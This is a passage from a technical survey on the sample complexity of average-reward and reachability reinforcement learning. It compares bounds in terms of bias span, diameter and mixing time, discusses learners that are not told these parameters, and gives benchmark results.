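If the rare-exit example is changed so that each step in *out* returns to *safe* with probability 0.01, the MDP becomes communicating and H rises from 0 to 100. If the learner then overlooks an exit of probability 10⁻⁵ and recommends the risky action, the long-run average drops only from 1 to 0.999, because each exit loses about 100 in reward but happens only once in 100,000 steps.

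This is an instance of a small-error lemma for average reward. Take a memoryless policy that has the same gain g from every state, and let h be its bias under the true probabilities P. Then

r(s) = g + h(s) − Σ P(s, s′) h(s′).

Average both sides over the states that the policy visits in the long run under the estimated probabilities P̂. The left side becomes the estimated gain ĝ. One more step under P̂ leaves the long-run distribution unchanged, so the average of h(s) equals the average of Σ P̂(s, s′) h(s′). This leaves

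ĝ − g = average of Σ [P̂(s, s′) − P(s, s′)] h(s′).

If the estimates misplace at most d of the probability, the right side is at most d times the span of h. For an optimal policy, the error in the gain is therefore at most dH. With H = 20 and ε = 0.05, the learner can miss a transition of probability 0.0025 in every state and still estimate that policy's gain to within ε.

The learned policy is harder to analyze because the same argument involves its bias span in the estimated MDP, which can be much larger than H. Zurek and Chen study the plug-in learner, which simply solves the estimated MDP without discounting. Their bound has H plus this span in place of H, and they show that the extra term cannot be dropped in general.

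### The reduction to discounted reward

Discounting keeps this span under control. The usual method estimates the MDP and then looks for a policy with a high discounted value, using a γ close enough to 1 that the policy also has a high long-run average. Wang and colleagues prove that this works when 1−γ is of order ε/H:

1. Multiplying a discounted value V by 1−γ puts it on the same scale as an average. A policy's gain is an average of (1−γ)V over the states that it visits in the long run, so the gain differs from (1−γ)V(s) by at most the spread of (1−γ)V over all states.
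2. If 1−γ = ε/H, this spread is at most 4ε for the policy with the best gain, and also for the policy with the best discounted value.
3. A policy whose discounted value is within Δ of the best therefore has a gain within 8ε + 3(1−γ)Δ of the best.

With Δ = H, the total loss is 11ε. Running the method with ε/12 instead of ε brings the loss below ε and gives the formula γ = 1 − ε/(12H). For H = 20 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon is 4,800 steps. Discounted values can be as high as 4,800, but the learner only has to get within 20 of the optimal value.

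With these choices, the general bound for discounted tasks, of order SA/((1−γ)³Δ²), becomes SAH/ε³. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2023) removes a factor of 1/ε by bounding the variance of the total discounted reward more tightly. The older argument allows a variance of 1/(1−γ)², as if a run could be lucky or unlucky over its whole effective horizon. But if state values differ by only about H, each stretch of H steps contributes a variance of order H². The effective horizon contains 1/((1−γ)H) such stretches, so the total variance is of order H/(1−γ). In the example with H = 20, this is 240 times smaller than the older bound on the variance, ignoring constants.

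### Guessing H too low or too high

Suppose a robot at a site called *near* can either work, earning 0.88 per step, or try to travel to a site called *far*. Travelling earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.01 per step. At *far*, the robot earns 1 per step, and it can return to *near* in one step. The best long-run average reward is 1, and the bias span H and diameter D are both 100. The user asks for ε = 0.1 and sets the discount factor γ = 1 − ε/(12H) using a guess for H.

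| Guess for H | Effective horizon | Discounted value of working at *near* | Discounted value of travelling | Samples relative to the correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 528 | 514 | 1/20 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 10,560 | 11,901 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 105,600 | 119,900 | 10 |

With a guess of 5, working at *near* has the higher discounted value, so the learner recommends it. That policy's long-run average reward is 0.12 below the best, which violates the guarantee. More data doesn't correct the error, because γ is wrong, and it makes the learner more likely to recommend the same policy.

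The proofs require only an upper bound on H, so the guarantee still holds if the guess is too high, but the number of samples grows in proportion to the guess.

### From mixing time to span

Early bounds for the generative model required every policy to have a finite mixing time, so they did not apply if even one policy moved in a cycle. In 2021, Jin and Sidford introduced the reduction to discounted reward, still using the largest mixing time of any policy, t, as the parameter. They also proved that SAt/ε² samples are necessary in the worst case. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) matches this order by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − ε/(19t′), where t′ is closely related to the mixing time.

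Wang and colleagues questioned why the number of samples needed to learn the best policy should depend on the worst one, and replaced t with H. Zurek and Chen's 2023 bound then reached the optimal order in H. H is at most 8 times the mixing time of an optimal policy, however slowly the other policies mix.

The table applies the bounds to an MDP with S = 100, A = 10, t = 100, H = 20 and D = 10,000, for ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

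| Year | Parameter | Order of the bound | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mixing time | SAt²/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 2021 | Mixing time | SAt/ε³ | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 2022 | Span | SAH/ε³ | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2023 | Mixing time | SAt/ε² | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 2023 | Span | SAH/ε² | 8 × 10⁶ |
| 2024 | Diameter | SAD/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |

For this MDP, the bound in D is 500 times the best bound in H. All these bounds except the first are for methods that estimate the transition probabilities. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (Lee, Bravo and Cominetti, 2025) analyses a method that estimates the values of state-action pairs directly and needs less memory. Its bound is of order SAH²/ε², or 1.6 × 10⁸ samples here.

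### The settled rates

Zurek and Chen settled the rates for both H and D up to constant factors in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, which also contains their discounted bounds. Earlier results contained extra logarithms, for example of 1/ε. The new bounds are of order

SAH/ε² × log(SA/δ) and SAD/ε² × log(SA/δ).

The theorem for H covers weakly communicating MDPs. The learner draws n samples for each state-action pair, sets the effective horizon to √(nH/ln(8SA/δ)) and solves the estimated MDP with that discount. With probability at least 1−δ, the long-run average of the resulting policy is at most

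802 × √(H ln(8SA/δ)/n)

below the best. The theorem for D covers communicating MDPs and uses no discounting. The learner solves the estimated MDP for long-run average reward and, among the policies with the best average there, picks one with the best bias. Its loss is at most

54 × √(D ln(24S³A/δ)/n).

The matching lower bounds build on a construction by Wang and colleagues. Its basic unit is a pair of states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and transitions between them are rare. In the rewarding state, the learner has to find the one action that is slightly less likely to leave than the others. For D = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that action leaves with probability 0.0008 and the others with probability 0.00112. To tell them apart, the learner has to observe on the order of 1/ε² departures, and each departure takes on the order of D samples. A tree of connecting states joins many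 copies of this pair, and the learner has to test every action in every copy. H is also of order D in these MDPs, so the same construction gives the lower bound for H.

Zurek and Chen's lower bound, like their bound for discounted rewards, applies only to nonadaptive sampling, but it covers learners that return randomised policies. Wang and colleagues' bound also covers adaptive sampling, but it contains log(1/δ) instead of log(SA/δ) and applies only to learners that return deterministic policies.

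The constants change the comparison between H and D. For the MDP in the table and δ = 0.05, the theorem for H requires 6.2 × 10¹³ samples in total and the theorem for D requires 2.6 × 10¹⁴, so the factor of 500 shrinks to about 4. If D were less than about 120 times H, the theorem for D would require fewer samples. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise the constants.

The lower bound is far below the upper bound. It applies only to accuracies of 1/128 or finer, so it doesn't cover 0.05. For an accuracy of 0.005 and a diameter of 10,000, the lower bound is 7.6 × 10⁷ samples and the upper bound is 2.6 × 10¹⁶.

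### What the ranking means for a user

Since H is at most D and at most three times the largest mixing time, a user who can bound either of these also has a bound on H. But it is often better to bound H directly, by estimating how long the system takes to recover from its worst state. An engineer who knows that repairing a machine takes at most ten steps on average can declare H = 10 without knowing how often the machine breaks, which they would need to know to give a lower bound on p_min.

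This works only if the user knows which state is best. In the robot example, the true value of H is 100, but someone who regards *near* as the normal state might declare H = 1, because the robot can always return there in one step.

H also depends on which policy is optimal, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Raising the reward at *far* from 0.87 to 0.89 per step would change the robot's optimal policy from staying at *near* to travelling to *far*, and would raise H from 0.88 to 89. D would remain 100 because it does not depend on rewards. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) shows that a learner can still achieve the rate for H without being told its value.

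The advantage of H over D also depends on having a generative model. Suppose the machine that breaks with probability 0.0001 has two unlabelled buttons, one for "repair" and one for "wait". With a generative model, the learner can try both buttons in the broken state, and 14 tries of each are enough to identify the right one with 95 per cent probability. In a single run, the learner has to wait about 10,000 steps for the first breakdown, and until then it cannot know which button to recommend. H is 5 in both settings. Tuynman and colleagues prove that without a generative model, no number of steps polynomial in S, A and H is enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy in every MDP.

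Regret is different, because a breakdown does not add to regret until it happens. Wang and colleagues cite a regret bound of order √(SAHT) over T steps of a single run, with no dependence on D. However, the learner must know H, and Zurek and Chen noted in 2024 that the only known algorithm achieving this bound was computationally inefficient.

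## Can the learner do without being told the parameter?

If the user cannot supply a parameter, the learner can estimate it, tune its settings to the data without an estimate, or try a series of increasingly cautious guesses. With a generative model, tuning solves the problem for long-run average reward, but for reachability the learner can only guess.

### Estimating the bias span

The formula γ = 1 − ε/(12H) suggests estimating H first. Tuynman and colleagues prove that this can take arbitrarily many samples, even if H is small and the learner has a generative model. Their example has three states:

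- In *home*, the learner can stay, which earns 0.5 per step, or leave for *road*.
- In *road*, it can go back to *home* in one step or travel on, which gets it to *away* with probability p per step.
- In *away*, it can stay, which earns 1 with probability R and otherwise 0, or return to *home* in one step.

Moving between states earns nothing. If R is below 0.5, the best policy stays at *home*, which is one step from both other states, so H is 0.5. If R is above 0.5, the best policy stays in *away*, and a run that starts at *home* loses R on each of the 1 + 1/p steps it takes to get there. With p = 0.01 and R = 0.51, H is 51.5.

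To bound H tightly, the learner must determine whether R is above or below 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 samples are enough to tell 0.49 from 0.51 with 95 per cent confidence, but telling 0.4999 from 0.5001 takes 184 million. The number of samples needed grows without limit as R approaches 0.5 from below, while H stays at 0.5, so no function of S, A, H, δ and the desired precision bounds it.

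In the example, the learner is uncertain about a reward, although most of the theory takes rewards as known. If we replace *away* with two states, one that earns 1 and one that earns 0, the learner is uncertain about the transition probabilities instead.

A learner can act well without answering the question. If R is 0.4999, staying in *away* earns only 0.0001 less reward per step than staying at *home*. So estimating H can be much harder than finding a good policy.

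### Estimating the diameter

The diameter does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on which policy earns most. In the three-state example, D is 101 for every R. With a generative model, Tuynman and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Start with a guess W = 1.
2. Sample every state-action pair until the errors in its estimated next-state probabilities add up to at most 1/(4W).
3. For each pair of states, compute the shortest expected travel time under the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow.
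4. If the longest of these times exceeds W, double W and return to step 2. Otherwise, multiply that time by a safety factor and return the result.

The favourable times never exceed the true ones, so the doubling ends once W reaches D. By then, the estimates are accurate enough to bound how far the true times exceed the favourable ones. With probability at least 1−δ, the result lies between D and 4D.

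Since H is at most D, the learner can use this result as its upper bound on H in the reduction to discounted reward. Up to logarithms, the whole procedure takes on the order of

SAD/ε² + S²AD²

samples. The second term is the cost of estimating D, and it can dominate. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.0001, D is 10,000. With ε = 0.05, the first term is 1.6 × 10⁷ and the second is 8 × 10⁸. A learner that knew H = 5 would need on the order of 8,000 samples.

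The undiscounted plug-in method of Zurek and Chen reaches the rate SAD/ε² without estimating D, but it has no stopping rule.

### Estimating a mixing time

A learner can also try to measure a policy's mixing time from one long run. In the drifting environment with p = 0.001 and p′ = 0.0005, the mixing time for ε = 0.05 is about 1,700 steps. The learner has to see about 100 departures from state 1 to estimate p to within roughly 10 per cent. Each round trip takes 3,000 steps on average, so 100 of them take about 300,000 steps. If p and p′ were a thousand times smaller, a run of that length would probably contain no departure at all.

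The largest mixing time over all policies is even harder to bound. Suppose each step of the shuttle has a small probability q of staying in the same state. The mixing time at ε = 1/4 is then about 0.35/q steps, or 350,000 for q = 10⁻⁶, and it is infinite for q = 0. A run of 1,000 steps will almost certainly look the same in both cases. If the user can rule out q = 0, the learner can continue until a step leaves the state unchanged, but it cannot bound in advance how long that will take.

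Here too, the estimate is harder to get than a good policy. The shuttle's long-run average reward is 0.5 for every q.

### A check that needs no parameter

For average reward, a learner can check a proposed solution without knowing how hard the problem is. Take any guess b(s) for the bias of each state, and compute

c(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s′) − b(s)].

In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward lies between the smallest and largest values of c(s). A policy that chooses the maximising actions earns a long-run average of at least the smallest c(s). If the guess is exactly right, c(s) is the same in every state.

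For the machine that breaks with probability 0.05, suppose the learner guesses that *working* is worth 3 more than *broken*. Then c is 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85 for *working* and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for *broken*, so the best average lies between 0.6 and 0.85. With the correct difference of 4, both values of c are 0.8.

Tuynman and colleagues base their anytime interval on this check. They replace the unknown sums Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s′) with confidence intervals, and the result is valid for any sequence of guesses b.

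Lee and colleagues update the guess repeatedly. At step k, the new guess is a weighted average of the first guess and the usual update, with weight k/(k+2) on the update. Without sampling errors, the spread between the largest and smallest c(s) after k steps is at most 4/(k+1) times the span of the initial error. If that span is 20, about 800 steps reduce the spread to 0.1. The learner does not need to know the span of the initial error, because it can estimate the spread directly. With probability 1, the method stops after finitely many samples.

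### Horizon calibration

The method of Lee and colleagues needs on the order of SAH²/ε² samples. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* removes the extra factor of H with a technique called horizon calibration:

1. Draw n samples for each state-action pair and estimate the MDP.
2. Solve the estimated MDP with several discount factors, whose effective horizons are the powers of 2 between √n and n.
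3. From each solution, compute an interval for the best long-run average.
4. If the narrowest interval is wider than ε, double n and start again with new samples. Otherwise, return the policy that belongs to it.

The intervals rely on two bounds that hold for every γ and do not involve H. A policy's long-run average reward is at least (1−γ) times its lowest discounted value, and the best long-run average reward is at most (1−γ) times the highest optimal discounted value.

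The robot that can work at *near* or travel to *far* shows how this check detects a bad discount factor. With an effective horizon of 600, the best policy works at *near*. Ignoring sampling errors, its lowest value is 528 and the highest is 600, so the interval runs from 0.88 to 1, which is too wide for ε = 0.1. With a horizon of 12,000, the best policy travels, and the interval runs from 0.992 to 1. A learner that guessed H = 5 and used the horizon of 600 without the check would have returned the wrong policy.

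With sampling errors, a longer horizon is not always better. Up to constants and logarithms, the error for an effective horizon T is at most

H/T + √((H+1)/n) + T/n.

The first term is the loss from discounting. The last term reflects how much sampling errors can distort the values over a long horizon. For H = 24 and n = 1,000,000, the candidate horizons include the following.

| Effective horizon T | H/T | √((H+1)/n) | T/n | Total |
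|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| 4,096 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| 65,536 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 524,288 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

A learner that knew H would choose a horizon near √(n(H+1)) = 5,000. The calibrating learner cannot compute this table, but it can replace H with the span of the discounted values in its estimated MDP. By then trying all the candidates, it achieves the same rate as a learner that knows H.

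The chosen horizon is not an estimate of H. In the three-state example with R close to 0.5, the interval becomes narrow even though the learner still cannot tell whether H is 0.5 or 51.5.

The published constants make the stopping rule unusable. For S = 10, A = 4, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, one term of the interval alone prevents the rule from stopping until n reaches about 5 × 10¹⁸ samples per pair, however small H is. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise the constants and expect smaller ones to work.

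A variant for a fixed number of samples can do better than the rate in H. It limits the span of the values during planning, tries several limits and keeps the policy with the best certified average. Its loss is at most

(loss of π) + √((span of π + 1)/n)

for every policy π with the same average from all states, again without constants and logarithms. In the robot example, working at *near* loses 0.12 but has a span of only 0.88, while travelling loses nothing and has a span of 100. By this formula, the simpler policy gives the better guarantee as long as n is below about 5,200.

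The next table compares methods that need no prior knowledge, using the MDP from the discussion of average reward (S = 100, A = 10, t = 100, H = 20, D = 10,000 and ε = 0.05). It includes a 2024 Q-learning method that gradually raises its discount factor and, like delayed Q-learning, stores one value per state-action pair.

| Method | Order of the bound | Samples | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
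| Q-learning with rising discount | SAt⁸/ε⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | No |
| Diameter estimation | SAD/ε² + S²AD² | 10¹³ | Yes |
| Undiscounted plug-in | SAD/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ | No |
| Lee and colleagues | SAH²/ε² | 1.6 × 10⁸ | Yes |
| Horizon calibration | SAH/ε² | 8 × 10⁶ | Yes |

### Why this does not work for reachability

The rare-exit example illustrates a feature of average reward that reachability lacks. Each step earns 1 in *safe* and 0 in *out*. The risky action leaves *safe* with probability p, and a run in *out* returns to *safe* with probability q per step.

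To check the policy that always takes the risky action, the learner can guess that *safe* is worth d more than *out*. Then c is 1 − pd for *safe* and qd for *out*. If q = 0.01 and d = 100, these values are 1 − 100p and 1. After 3,000 tries without an exit, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.001, and therefore that the policy's average is at least 0.9, without knowing whether p is exactly zero.

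If q = 0, then c is 0 for *out*, whatever d is. The interval never becomes narrow, and the policy's true average from *safe* is 1 if p = 0 and 0 otherwise.

The learner therefore needs information about q, the probability of returning from *out*. A generative model lets it sample transitions from *out* directly, without waiting for a rare exit. Under the communicating assumption, q is positive, so the learner will eventually see a return if it keeps sampling. Without that assumption, a learner that has seen no return cannot tell whether q is zero or just small.

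If the objective is to stay in *safe* forever, a single exit violates it, so returning later doesn't help. Checking a guessed value against the equation it should satisfy also fails here. If a policy leaves *safe* with probability p at each step, its probability V of staying there forever must satisfy V = (1−p)V. The guess V = 1 misses this equation by only p, which could be one in a million, although the true value is 0.

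### Without a generative model

Even for average reward, a learner confined to a single run may need a very long time. Tuynman and colleagues prove this with an MDP that works like a combination lock. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, but each step there has a small probability of moving the learner into the lock. To get out, the learner must choose the right action in each of S−1 states in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start of the lock.

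The probability of a drop is 16ε/A^(S−1). For 30 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, the first drop takes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ steps on average, or about 5,700 years at a million steps per second. Until then, the learner has no information about the combination. It cannot ignore the lock either, because the long-run reward of a policy that acts at random there averages at most 0.39, while that of the best policy averages almost 1.

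H is at most 30 in this example, because a policy that enters the right combination gets out quickly. But every learner needs on the order of A^(S−1)/ε steps on average for at least one combination. A learner with a generative model could sample the lock's 116 state-action pairs directly.

The diameter D is exponential here, so a bound in terms of D is still possible. Tuynman and colleagues give an algorithm for a single run that needs no prior knowledge and takes on the order of SAD²/ε² steps for small ε. The extra factor of D comes from travelling to the states the algorithm samples. It is not known whether SAD/ε² steps are enough.

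A learner can still achieve a regret bound in H in a single run without being told H. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* cites a 2024 algorithm by Boone and Zhang that does this. However, the bound appears to reach the best order only after about S⁴⁰A²⁰H¹⁰ steps, which is roughly 10⁶⁵ for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 20.

### Guessing p_min in stages

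A regret algorithm can start with a low guess for H and double it when necessary. Tuynman and colleagues note that this does not work when the learner must find a policy and stop, because it must then know when its guess is good enough. Palasamudram and colleagues accept this limitation for reachability and drop the requirement to stop.

Their algorithm needs reset access and runs in stages k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Stage k assumes that p_min is at least p_k, and aims for accuracy ε_k with failure probability δ_k, where

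p_k = ε_k = δ_k = 2⁻ᵏ.

Each stage has three steps:

1. Run N_k simulations. At each step, choose a random action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage.
2. Find the end components with the usual test, using p_k in place of p_min, and collapse each into a single state.
3. Compute new lower and upper bounds on the values and derive a memoryless policy from them.

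The transition counts carry over from one stage to the next. The value bounds do not, so errors in earlier bounds cannot persist.

The proof that this works begins with the fact that p_k eventually falls below p_min, however small p_min is. From then on, the PAC guarantee holds in every stage if N_k is large enough.

Second, a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the best value exceeds the next best by a positive gap. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, an ε_k-optimal policy must be exactly optimal. In the queue example with p = 0.01, the gap is 0.5, and p_k falls below p_min at stage 7.

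Third, the Borel–Cantelli lemma says that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. The events here are stages that return a suboptimal policy. From stage 7 on, their probabilities in the queue example add up to at most

1/128 + 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/64.

So with probability at least 98 per cent, the learner returns an optimal policy in every stage from the seventh on. If δ_k were 1/k instead, the sum would be infinite, and independent failures would recur forever.

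This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for reachability. The policies eventually become optimal in every MDP, but the stage at which this happens depends on the MDP and has no upper bound that holds for all MDPs.

### How small the gap can be

Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the gap from below for MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches a final state. Suppose all transition probabilities are fractions, and the probabilities of each state-action pair have a common denominator of at most m. The value of a policy solves a system of linear equations, so by Cramer's rule it is a ratio of two integers. The denominator is at most B = (2m)^(SA) · 2^S. Two different fractions with denominators of at most B differ by at least 1/B², so the gap is at least

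(2m)^(−2SA) · 2^(−2S).

In the queue example, S = 4, A = 2 and m = 100, so the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰. A user who relied on it would wait until stage 131, although the true gap of 0.5 is large enough from the second stage on. To use the bound, the user must also know m, which is another property of the unknown transition probabilities.

### Nine benchmarks

The proof requires N_k to be so large that every transition occurs often enough. In a single simulation, the least likely transition may occur with probability as low as (μp_k/A)^S. For ten states, two actions, μ = 0.1 and k = 7, that is about 10⁻³⁴. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large" and replace it in their experiments with a number that grows only quadratically in k. The program draws extra samples when the end-component test requires them. The experiments therefore test a heuristic version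 of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover.

They ran it ten times on each of nine standard models, with a limit of 36 hours. The median stage at which the policies settled was 2, and the average was 2.3. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) later reran the program and measured how far the midpoint of its value bounds was from the true value. The last column shows their median results after 36 hours.

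| Model | States | Best value | Policy settles at stage | Samples until then | Error in value, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 55 | 0.007 |
| philosophers | 956 | 1 | 2 | 35,487 | 0.020 |
| consensus | 272 | 1 | 2 | 397,467 | 0.039 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 1 | 2 | 453,868 | 0.007 |
| ij.10 | 1,023 | 1 | 2 | 822,547 | 0.11 |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 2 | 3,377,329 | 0.12 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 7 | 9,950,147 | 0.062 |
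| csma | 1,038 | 0.50 | 2 | 569,282,328 | 0.041 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 1 | 11,732 | 0.065 |

The learner finds good policies long before it can prove they are good. In the philosophers model, where several diners compete for shared forks, the policy settles at stage 2, but the value bounds only begin to converge around stage 16. At stage 2, the algorithm still assumes that no transition has a probability below 0.25.

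Some of these models are easy tests of whether a learner can choose a good policy. In zeroconf, every policy is within 0.00002 of the optimum. Chang and Bansal found that every simulation of firewire with random actions reached the target. Practically every policy succeeds in firewire because the model has no end components outside its final states.

### The learner never knows its stage

At any stage, the learner cannot tell whether p_k is already below p_min. If the exit from the queue has probability 0.0001, p_k falls below that value only at stage 14. Until then, the learner may treat the queue as closed and recommend the gamble, just as a learner given too high a bound on p_min can.

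In practice, the program stops when another stage narrows the bounds by no more than a set threshold. This rule has no guarantee, and in the queue it could end the search at the wrong policy.

Palasamudram and colleagues suggest applying the same scheme to other parameters, such as the mixing time or the ECD. With the ECD, the guarantee for each stage would hold even if that stage's guess were too low, but the learner would still not know whether a slower policy could do better.

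### Convergence without a model

Chang and Bansal obtain a guarantee in the limit with a form of undiscounted Q-learning. The algorithm stores an estimated probability of success for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair it just tried towards the highest estimate in the next state. It fixes the estimates at 1 in target states and 0 in other final states.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks errors by a factor γ at each update. Here, the expected time to the end of a run takes over that role. Let T_s be the longest expected time from state s to a final state under any policy. If errors are measured relative to T_s, an exact update shrinks the largest of them by a factor of at most

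1 − 1/(max over s of T_s),

because after one step, the expected remaining time is at least 1 lower. In the queue example with p = 0.01, the factor is 1 − 1/101. The learner does not need to know T_s. With probability 1, its estimates converge to the true values, and its policy is exactly optimal from some point on.

Convergence in the limit can still be extremely slow. Chang and Bansal use a step size of 1/N for the N-th visit to a pair. In the queue, the N-th wait removes 1/N of the remaining error if it leads to *goal* and leaves the estimate unchanged if it leads back to *queue*. For p = 0.01, the estimate averages about 0.19 after a billion waits and reaches an average of 0.5, the value of gambling, after about 7 × 10²⁹ waits.

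A second version updates each run from its last step to its first. The first update of a pair replaces its old estimate entirely, so one successful run can set the estimates to 1 all the way back to the start. This gives the right answer in the queue, and exact or nearly exact values within 215 samples on the six benchmarks whose best value is 1. But the first success would set the same estimates to 1 even if the true probability were 0.6. On pacman and csma, whose best values are near 0.5, the method needed about 10⁴ and 10⁷ samples to keep its error below 0.01.

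The theorem also assumes that the MDP has no end components outside the final states. Chang and Bansal point out that collapsing end components makes any MDP satisfy this assumption, and they did so beforehand for the three benchmarks that needed it. A learner in an unknown MDP would have to find the end components from samples, which again requires p_min or knowledge of the possible transitions.

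### Guarantees in the limit for LTL

Long-run average reward can also be used to obtain a guarantee in the limit. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues were the first to prove convergence for all of LTL, in 2024. They translate the formula into average reward and solve a sequence of discounted tasks whose discount factors approach 1. They prove that the values of the policies converge to the optimum, but not that the policies ever become exactly optimal.

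Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use a similar translation for learning in a single run. They restrict the objectives to absolute liveness, meaning that adding a finite beginning to a successful run never makes it fail. "Visit A infinitely often" meets this condition, but "never leave *safe*" does not. In a communicating MDP, the best probability of satisfying such an objective is either 0 or 1.

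Average-reward learning needs a communicating MDP, but combining the MDP with an automaton can make it non-communicating, for example if the automaton has a state it cannot leave. Kazemi and colleagues construct the automaton and its rewards so that the combined MDP remains communicating. The learner then needs no resets, and its policies converge to an optimal policy.

A PAC guarantee is still impossible under these restrictions. The objective F G *safe*, which requires a run to stay in *safe* from some point on, is an absolute liveness objective. In the communicating version of the rare-exit example, with p = 10⁻⁵ and q = 0.01, the risky action keeps the run in *safe* 99.9 per cent of the time. But the run leaves *safe* infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, while the harmless action satisfies it with probability 1. A learner that has not seen an exit cannot tell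 the two actions apart.

For LTL, a regret bound limits the loss after a given number of episodes, which convergence in the limit does not. Palasamudram and colleagues nevertheless consider it a weaker guarantee, because a learner with low regret may still use infinitely many suboptimal policies. The regret algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues also has to be given p_min.

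## How large the parameters are in real tasks, and what replaces them when states cannot be listed

Researchers rarely run PAC algorithms with the settings that the theorems require. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, observed that papers proposing such algorithms had mostly left out experiments or tuned the parameters until the guarantee no longer applied. With the prescribed settings, a learner keeps exploring long after it could have been earning reward. Kawaguchi's test used a chain of five states with γ = 0.95, where no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ) = 20, so a guarantee with ε = 20 is empty. Two established algorithms earned reasonable rewards there only with settings that made the guarantee void.

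In Kawaguchi's alternative, the learner adds h imaginary samples to each state-action pair, all leading to the best next state. After n real samples, the imaginary ones have a weight of h/(n+h), or 1 per cent for h = 8 and n = 792. This optimism fades like 1/n, while the allowance for sampling error in a PAC algorithm fades like 1/√n, so exploration ends much sooner. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, as the learner only has to come close to the value it could compute from the best model it could reach with h more samples per pair.

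Bounds that are far too large could still be useful if they ranked tasks correctly by difficulty.

### Testing the bounds on 155 games and mazes

Computing a bound for a particular task requires a complete list of its states and transitions, which few benchmarks provide. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compiled such lists for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari video games, 55 on the computer-generated game levels of Procgen and 33 on MiniGrid mazes. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and the largest tasks have tens of millions of states.

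They trained two standard deep RL algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task for five million steps. Both use neural networks and explore mostly at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. In 36 tasks, neither algorithm found one.

The table compares five bounds with PPO's results. T is the length of an episode. L is the covering length, the number of episodes of random play needed to try every state-action pair with probability at least 1/2. W is how many steps of future rewards a learner must consider to act optimally. E is a quantity that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. The third column gives the rank correlation between the bound and the number of steps PPO needed, and the fourth gives the median factor by which the two differ. The last column shows how often a threshold on the bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds.

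| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation | Median factor | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | TAᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | TL | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window | T²Aᵂ | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| R-MAX | SAT | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| New bound | T²Aᴱ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would be right in 61 per cent of cases, and the worst-case bound adds almost nothing to that baseline. The R-MAX bound is roughly the right size, but it hardly helps determine which of two tasks is harder, and smaller constants would not change that.

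### When random exploration is enough

In the worst case, random exploration takes exponentially long. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, looked for conditions under which it doesn't. They bound the covering length, which they count in steps, using two properties of a random walk through the MDP: the long-run fraction of time it spends in its least visited state, and the width of its narrowest bottleneck. If neither is exponentially small, random exploration followed by greedy choices is enough for a PAC guarantee.

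Two corridors with 21 cells each illustrate the condition. In the first, the actions "left" and "right" move the agent one cell, and a random walk from one end reaches the other after 420 steps on average. In the second, "left" sends the agent back to the beginning, and the same walk takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Both corridors have a diameter of 20, so a small diameter does not make random exploration efficient.

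In the first corridor, each action that leads from one state to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Liu and Brunskill call such actions locally symmetric, and most grid worlds have them too. They argue that the Atari game Pong roughly has this property, whereas Montezuma's Revenge, which returns the player to the start after each death, resembles the second corridor. Their argument for Pong considers only the angle of the incoming ball and ignores the ball's speed and the walls, so it is an illustration rather than a proof.

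Most tasks don't require covering every state, which helps explain why the covering length does so poorly in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues found a more useful condition. For each action, they computed the expected total reward of taking it once and then playing at random. Always choosing the action with the highest value is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

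The new bound extends this idea to tasks that also need some planning. It comes from an algorithm that fixes one action of the episode at a time:

1. Try every sequence of the next k actions, each followed by random play to the end of the episode.
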